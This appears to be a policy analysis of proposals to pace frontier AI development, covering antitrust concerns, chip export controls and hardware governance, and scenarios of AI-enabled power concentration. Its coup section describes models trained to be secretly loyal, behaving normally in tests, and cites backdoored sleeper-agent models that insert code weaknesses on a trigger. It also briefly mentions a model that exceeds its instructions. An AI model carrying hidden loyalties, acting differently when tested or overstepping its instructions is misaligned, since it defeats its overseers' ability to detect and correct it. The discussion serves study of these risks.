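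Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of the next AI (recursive self-improvement), and a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) criticizes him for not explaining how he reached that forecast.

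He proposed that each company accept embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this commitment let others watch Anthropic but did not slow it down.

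The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replied that Stigler had answered this question decades ago with his theory of regulation.

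Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four Californian bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he later backed two proposals in Congress and summed up OpenAI's approach as "Whatever we can get through". OpenAI has since suggested tracking progress by its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. A shared measure of progress would make a speed limit easier to write, but somebody outside the companies would have to check the numbers.

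On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which turned his call into an outline for legislation. It proposed risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and an agency that could block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones.

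### Antitrust law and the waiver

American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on the pace of AI development. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and Holland & Knight warn that courts could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

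The two requests differ greatly in their effect on competition. Companies that tell one another about a newly discovered danger still compete, but companies that agree when to train their next models have stopped competing on something customers care about. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is closer to the first request. It would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says the proposal has reportedly been added to the annual defence bill. As described, it wouldn't authorise an agreement to slow down.

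Antitrust officials doubted that developers needed even this much. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared combining regulation with an exemption to digging a moat. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that his commission was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, thought the law already allowed genuine cooperation on safety. The department's current antitrust chief offered to meet any developer with a concern.

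OpenAI agreed that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, and Lehane compared them to airlines' cooperation on safety. This disagreement between two supposed cartel partners is weak evidence against a cartel, because OpenAI was describing safety talks, not an agreement on pace.

### The charge of a cartel

Critics on the left and right think the leading developers want to protect themselves. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race when he proposed slowing it.

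The American Conservative makes the most direct financial argument. Developers spend enormous sums on training because each fears being overtaken. If all of them slowed down, each could spend less without losing its place. Amodei similarly wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason for companies to coordinate, but it also means a joint slowdown could be profitable even if it made nobody safer.

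Il Foglio describes a different mechanism, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A company adopts an expensive practice and then asks the government to impose it on everyone. If the practice costs an established company 1 per cent of its revenue and a newcomer 20 per cent, the law harms both, but the newcomer much more. No secret agreement is needed. The large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906 partly for this reason, according to Malone News, although they also wanted access to European markets and fought to make taxpayers pay for the inspectors.

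Whether Amodei's law would do this depends largely on how much computation it takes to bring a model under the law. He says the rules Anthropic supports fall "entirely or disproportionately" on frontier companies. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump adviser, objects that a bill drafted by Anthropic covers any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that training today's leading models takes about 100 times as many. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that the laws in California and New York start at 10<sup>26</sup>.

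A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would probably have covered GPT-4 in 2023, and if it stays fixed it will come to cover smaller companies. Sacks invests in start-ups, so he has his own interest in the answer. But his objection is specific, and Congress could easily meet it by raising the threshold over time or by exempting companies below a certain revenue, as California does for its strictest duties. If Anthropic resisted such changes without a safety reason, the case that it was acting out of self-interest would be much stronger.

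Two of Amodei's other positions are hard to reconcile with a plan to protect incumbents. Zvi quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Large companies usually want one national rule and some legal protection in return for following it. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which partly answers Karpf.

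His plan would also give the government power over Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make the company suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The restriction ended within weeks after informal talks. A company with that experience might fear a stronger regulator, or prefer one that has to follow a defined procedure.

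According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This concern about the regulator's motives applies even if Anthropic is entirely sincere.

Chinese competition makes a purely American cartel less plausible. American developers would gain little by slowing down together if customers could switch to Chinese models, which Hot Air describes as nearly as good and up to 30 times cheaper. Hot Air argues that the developers would then try to have those models shut out of the American market. There was also little sign of a joint slowdown by late November. Zvi records in *AI #195* that OpenAI and Google had both released new models that month.

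### Would a selfish company hold itself back?

A company that delays its own model while its rivals carry on gives them a chance to catch up. A wish to raise rivals' costs can't directly explain the delay, which raises only the company's own costs. Unilateral restraint is therefore better evidence of a public motive than support for a law that restrains everyone.

With the sequel, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work.

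Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which had seen some of Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

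OpenAI also held back, pausing some training after the Hugging Face attack and halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI presumably lost sales, and its rivals had more time to win its customers. These decisions would be hard to explain if developers cared only about beating one another.

But restraint can also serve a firm's commercial interests. A model that exceeds its instructions may damage customers' systems and expose its maker to lawsuits, so OpenAI had commercial reasons not to sell one. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which limited its loss from withholding the other model. Anthropic is using part of its delay to make its models and research secrets harder to steal, which protects the public from thieves and Anthropic from competitors.

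Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons, but the rise makes it harder to claim that the delay was a sacrifice for shareholders. Some critics doubt that the delay was voluntary, and Hot Air quotes a suggestion that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the slip as restraint. The transfer of so many staff makes this less likely, but only someone with access to the original schedule could rule it out.

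A real sacrifice might also be an investment in a favourable law. Suppose that the six-week delay costs Anthropic $10 billion and raises the chance of Congress passing its preferred law by 20 percentage points. Both figures are invented, and the delay may do much less to persuade Congress. On these figures, a purely selfish company would accept the delay if the law were worth more than $50 billion to it. That is a little over 3 per cent of Anthropic's value when it went public, which Hot Air puts at about $1.5 trillion. The example shows only that a large company could rationally pay a lot for credibility.

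The waiting period is also consistent with either concern for safety or self-interest. Anthropic makes its own new models wait 14 days but wants a law that would make everyone wait at least 60. A company worried about safety might stop at 14 days because waiting longer than its competitors would give the lead to a less careful one. A selfish company would also choose a short wait for itself while lobbying for a longer one that bound its rivals.

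Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A long extension would be hard to explain as lobbying if Congress had already rejected the law and other developers were still releasing new models.

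## Technical and policy evidence on control of compute

Many plans for checking that companies obey a limit on AI development, such as Amodei's speed limit, rely on compute because a building full of chips is far harder to hide than code. But whoever can withhold chips can also decide who gets to build advanced AI.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, were the first to explain in full why governments might regulate AI through compute. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas anyone who has a data file or an algorithm can copy it. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count chips and the operations they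 perform. A few companies also dominate several steps in the chip supply chain.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres, according to estimates from 2021 and 2023. These shares are several years old, and competition has since grown, at least in China. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

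Control through compute works only while few companies can make the chips, so a controller has a reason to keep newcomers out of chipmaking, whether or not they are dangerous. Using the control can also encourage newcomers. In the Townhall article, a former congressman who voted in 1998 to treat American commercial satellites as munitions says foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He is arguing against new chip controls, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theory model with a similar result, in which very strict export controls speed up the rival country's own development, while very lax ones are easy to evade.

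Developers may also eventually need fewer chips, or chips in fewer places. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari notes that it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier models.

### Levers, from reports to remote switches

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. Those rated "deployable" have a working version, those rated "near-term" need engineering but no fundamental research, and those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The table lists six levers in rough order of intrusiveness.

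| Lever | Who would probably hold it | What else the holder could do with it | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | A national regulator | Learn companies' plans and leak them | Deployable |
| Chip registry | A government or international body | Find its opponents' computers | Near-term |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies | Watch or turn away competitors | Near-term |
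| Export licences | The exporting country | Sell permission or trade it for favours | Deployable |
| Location verification | Chipmakers, on a government's behalf | Map other countries' data centres | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
| Remote limits on use | Whoever issues the unlocking codes | Slow or stop anyone's computers | Requires R&D |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs and computing clusters until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures reported by the companies themselves, and Ansari found no government that had an independent technical way to check them. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use distillation to make a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

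A registry would track each chip from manufacture to disposal. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so registering new chips would be feasible. Sastry and colleagues warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the registry.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the large data centres outside China, so they would be checking some of their own competitors in AI. One proposal would limit what they learn by having them count the chip-hours each customer uses without looking at its data or code. But customers can split their work between providers. The think tank RAND calculated that a training run of 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations could in theory be split into 58 runs of 10<sup>22</sup>. Providers could catch this by sharing records, but each would then learn more about its rivals' customers.

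To verify a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Researchers whom Ansari cites estimate that setting up and maintaining such a system would cost under $1 million over several years.

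Remote limits give the most control, because they work after the buyer has installed the chip. In one design, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expires. In another, thousands of small security blocks each count down an allowance and disable part of the chip when it runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. Ansari reports an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such controls, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

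The main objection to a remote switch is political, since few countries would want a foreign government to be able to turn off their computers. Someone inside the controlling country could also use the switch against domestic opponents.

### Selling exceptions to a ban

Export licensing is the only one of these measures with a long record of use on advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, on the grounds that they could support military uses and advanced AI. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, but in 2025 the US government restricted the H20 too.

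Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα* reports that in August 2025 the White House said it would license the H20 after all, in return for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from selling it in China. The following month, China reportedly told its technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for them. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China and raised the government's share to 25 per cent. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* quotes him as saying that the money would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers.

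The Commerce Department made the new policy a rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions. Chinese buyers had to pass checks, and the chips had to undergo independent testing in the United States. Chips imported for export to China incurred a 25 per cent tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxed the imports instead. Exports also couldn't reduce the supply available to American customers or exceed half the quantity sold to them. These limits could reduce the number of chips reaching China, but they also gave American AI companies priority, which would benefit them even if the chips posed no danger.

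By May, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped, partly because China had its own controls. In August, China began admitting small numbers of H200s case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The company then stopped the shipments without publicly explaining why, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it too has a stake in restricting this trade.

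A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the sales by saying that controlled exports would strengthen American technology. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had long argued that the ban helped his Chinese competitors. These arguments could justify letting Nvidia sell the chips, but they don't explain why the government should take a share.

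A controller that takes a share of sales allowed as exceptions to a ban has an unusual incentive to keep the ban, because nobody would pay for permission without it, and to grant exceptions, because it earns nothing from sales it blocks. If it cared mainly about this income, it would approve sales that were too dangerous and keep restrictions that had stopped being useful.

The sums are too small to explain American policy on their own. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, while the federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year. The power to grant exceptions was probably more useful as leverage in trade talks with Beijing. Trump announced the H200 decision after meeting President Xi.

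Personal ties may also have mattered. Lau and colleagues report that Huang had built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months to sell the H200. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 in a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate him, which it did 11 days later.

Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The department handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) cites a Senate letter that puts Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024, so Nvidia had a large commercial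 interest in the outcome. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it placed Megaspeed under trade restrictions on the day Huang returned. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, influenced his decisions, but have not reported any findings.

If these suspicions are right, the problem is closer to regulatory capture than to bureaucratic ambition. A company that the Commerce Department regulates had an ally in the president, who could overrule the department.

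### New powers over rented chips

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. It covers companies based in China, Macau and 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

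At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and take nearly 13 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. The limit therefore allows many ordinary business uses but makes training an advanced model slow.

The rule still applies after a chip has left the United States, so a foreign data centre that later starts renting out restricted amounts of computing power needs permission, even for chips it already has. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Customer checks thus became part of export law seven months after Ansari rated them "near-term".

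The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipment. The exemption has a security reason, because American courts can punish those companies more easily, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

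BIS has gained power over remote access to AI chips without a new law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already banned renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If that claim stands, the agency could pursue companies for past conduct that its own guidance seemed to allow.

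BIS doesn't seem to have started this apparent mission creep. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. As with the changes to the AI testing center, the push came from above the agency.

Congress may soon add more powers. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, the last of the committee leaders whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include three bills in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the package.

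- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China and extend American controls to foreign toolmakers after a period of negotiation with allies.

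Eastland says the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say an updated text from November would make it permanent. Congress would have to reconsider the ban only if it were temporary.

The chip industry's trade association called the proposed tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. Nvidia's plan makes the objection less convincing, although it's much easier to track a cooperative customer's chips than those of a customer trying to cheat.

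Among AI developers, Anthropic has publicly supported all three bills. OpenAI was less consistent. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the company had stopped pushing for controls. In November it privately told lawmakers that it supported tighter controls, according to *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* (Kasanmascheff). OpenAI argues that a lead in chips lets American developers slow down when they need to and gives governments time to improve oversight.

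The same lead would protect American developers from cheaper Chinese rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla report that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told the outlet that American companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell to China. The government therefore hears from powerful companies on both sides, which may make it harder for either side to capture the policy completely. Neither side represents smaller countries that want to buy chips.

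### Binding whoever holds the switch

Several researchers have proposed that no single government should be able to control chips remotely. In the simplest version, based on the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, each government holds a cryptographic key, and the chips carry out a command only when enough of the keys are used.

Requiring more governments to agree makes abuse less likely if their keys shut chips down, but more likely if their keys approve training runs. Suppose five governments hold keys and each has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to shut down other countries' chips for selfish reasons. If any one of them could do it alone, the chance of abuse would be 41 per cent. If three had to agree, it would be under 1 per cent. But if a training run needed all five governments' approval, any one of them could block it, and the chance of a selfish veto would again be 41 per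 cent. These figures assume that the governments decide independently, which close allies often don't.

Requiring consent to change the rules could also prevent change, as the five nuclear-weapon states' vetoes help to prevent amendments to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. To avoid this, restrictions could expire unless most key-holders renewed them.

Ansari rates multi-party control "speculative", the lowest rating on the scale. Nobody has built a prototype, and nobody has settled who would choose the key-holders or what would happen if one stopped responding. The cryptography for requiring several signatures is well established, so most of the remaining work is connecting it securely to chips and persuading governments to accept it.

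Open specifications would let outsiders check that a chip's control circuit does only what its designers claim. Open designs for ordinary security circuits exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and researchers have suggested using them in a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce agreed rules. That processor is still only a proposal. Publishing its design wouldn't prove that the factory had followed it, and Ansari regards a back door added during design or manufacture as the most serious threat from a hostile state.

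A control with a narrow function gives its holder less to abuse. A location check, for instance, could reveal only whether a chip was inside a permitted region, not its exact position or what it was computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls and periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover. The November rule partly follows the first recommendation through its 12-million-unit limit. BIS could lower that limit with another rule, but nobody could expand a function fixed in a chip's circuits without replacing the chip.

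Fixed circuits can also make a bad controller harder to remove. In the design with thousands of security blocks, the manufacturer builds the controller's public key permanently into the chip so that a thief can't substitute another. If the controller later became corrupt, a new government or treaty body couldn't simply take over with its own key. Building in keys for several independent parties would reduce this danger, but somebody would have to choose them before the chips were made.

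Auditing whoever controls compute requires no new hardware. The public knows how many chips the Commerce Department approved for China because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records in November 2026, six months after the date they covered. Such disclosures depend on a politician's decision because American law keeps most export-licensing information confidential and exempts most licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Congress could require the department to publish regularly what it approves, what the government receives in return and which companies lobbied for it. Some details would have to stay confidential to protect investigations and trade secrets, but an inspector with security clearance could still examine them.

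## Scenario studies and expert judgement on AI-enabled power concentration

Nobody has used AI to take over a country, so the evidence on this danger consists of reasoned conjecture and expert opinion. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, is one of the most detailed studies. It examines how a very small group could use AI that outperforms human experts to seize power, even in an established democracy.

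### How a small group could seize power

The argument is that anyone seizing power has until now needed other people's help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out the new government's orders, and engineers have to keep the networks running. If AI can do this work, a plotter needs fewer willing people.

A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. This could happen openly, for example if a government automated its forces to keep up with a rival country. Making the AI systems follow the chain of command would seem natural, but whoever headed that chain would then control a workforce with no loyalty to a constitution or to the public.

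The head of an AI company could also have a model trained to be secretly loyal, behaving normally in tests but serving that person when an opportunity arose. If the armed forces bought the model, the loyalty would come with it, and a model that helped to train its successors could pass the loyalty on. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. This behaviour persisted through standard safety training. But following a simple trigger is much easier than pursuing one person's interests for years without being noticed.

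The third route is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might be the only ones able to use AI that excels at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. This group could run many copies at once, while the people meant to supervise the group had nothing comparable. It could use this advantage to pursue the other two routes, for example by planting hidden loyalties in systems that other organisations rely on.

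### Enforcers who can refuse

In August 1991 hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers acted half-heartedly, and enough legislators got inside to vote down the decree within hours.

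Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, each of whom has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 8 per cent. If AI cuts the number of officers to three, that chance rises to 86 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so one refusal may set off others, or everyone may wait for somebody else to go first, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer who might refuse.

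Rulers also have to keep their helpers content. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that leaders who depend on many supporters provide public goods, because private favours for so many people would be too expensive. A ruler with automated soldiers and officials would depend on far fewer people and could neglect everyone else. A honeybee queen, by contrast, depends on thousands of workers to enforce her near-monopoly on reproduction.

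Automation would change ordinary regulators too. An agency that used AI could inspect more companies for less money, which would help where enforcement is so burdensome that too little of it gets done. But human inspectors can leak documents or resign if a minister tells them to harass a critic's company, and an agency that automated their jobs would lose that safeguard.

### How restraint and racing can both leave one winner

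The power to stop others from building AI is different from the power to command it. An agency that held every developer to the same limit, including the government's own projects, would not give anyone an army of machines. The danger comes from exempting one developer, which would then have no competitor able to match or expose it.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes how power could become concentrated for good reasons. In one of its two endings, the US government gives the leading American AI developer most of its domestic rivals' computing power, partly so that the developer can slow down and make its AI safe without being overtaken. A small committee of officials and executives ends up in charge of superhuman AI. Some members are tempted to take over, but they don't because the committee agrees that the AI should obey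 only the group as a whole. The story is useful for spotting a weak point in a plan, but it isn't evidence of how often such a committee would reach that agreement.

The AI race can also produce a single winner if nobody intervenes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what happens after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If AGI then improves itself fast enough, the first project to build it could become a de facto world government, even if nobody planned one.

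A lead matters more when AI speeds up research. In a hypothetical example, a developer that is three months ahead and whose new AI makes research ten times faster can make two and a half years' progress at the old pace before its nearest rival gets the same boost. Forethought also lists the possibility that not much happens, because progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. But the example shows why an open race doesn't guarantee lasting competition. A regulator that wants to prevent domination may have to restrain the leader, which has the most resources to resist, more than the followers.

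### One AI project or several

Some people have proposed merging the leading Western AI projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, examines what this would change.

The best argument for a single project is that it would have no Western rival to beat, so it could be careful and pause for several months when AI was becoming dangerous. It would also have more money for security, government help against spies, and fewer separate systems to defend. These benefits depend partly on China. If merging the American projects put the United States further ahead, the merged project would have more time, but China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models. The merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

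The case for several projects rests mainly on the dangers of concentrated power. Competing developers have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to stay in business, so the rest of society gets access to powerful AI. A single project could withhold its best models, and it could more easily plant hidden loyalties in them because there would be fewer qualified outsiders to examine them. It would probably also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

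Safeguards for a single project could include letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or barring it from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that these would be enough, because a monopoly could abandon them later, whereas a developer with competitors has to keep selling to survive. It tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but it calls the question very uncertain and thinks regulation could prevent much of the damage from racing.

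A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is designed to get the benefits of a monopoly without giving one country full control. Its model is Intelsat, the body that Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and all members would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that agreed to stop such training would receive cheap access to the AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a share of the profits. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade. The nuclear treaty offers a similar bargain, but without a share of profits.

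The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, and cooperating countries would hold 10 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

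Only the condition on founders is sure to restrain the United States. Companies and individuals can't vote, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the 77 percentage points that carry votes, just over two-thirds. It would still need the support of five of the other eight founders. The strength of that restraint would depend on how independent those allies were and on who decided which decisions counted as major.

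Forethought openly says Washington might accept the plan because it "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". The plan deliberately offers the suppressor this private reward because it would fail without American support. To limit the reward, all the founders could use switches to shut down the project's data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model, so the United States could not simply take over. The hardware for this shared control has largely not been built.

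The two proposals contradict each other less than they seem to. The 2024 paper is mostly about a project tied to the US government, and the 2026 plan gives allied governments a veto over that project's most important decisions. The plan's author still worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, and is not confident that the plan would be better than well-regulated private companies. The veto would answer the most serious objection to a single project if it worked, but if it failed, the plan would have removed the competing developers without replacing them.

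### What 272 experts said

Surveys can show whether specialists outside Forethought share these worries. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79 per cent of the experts completed all three.

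Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the highest-rated risks.

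| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. When all the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them, 23.5 per cent chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

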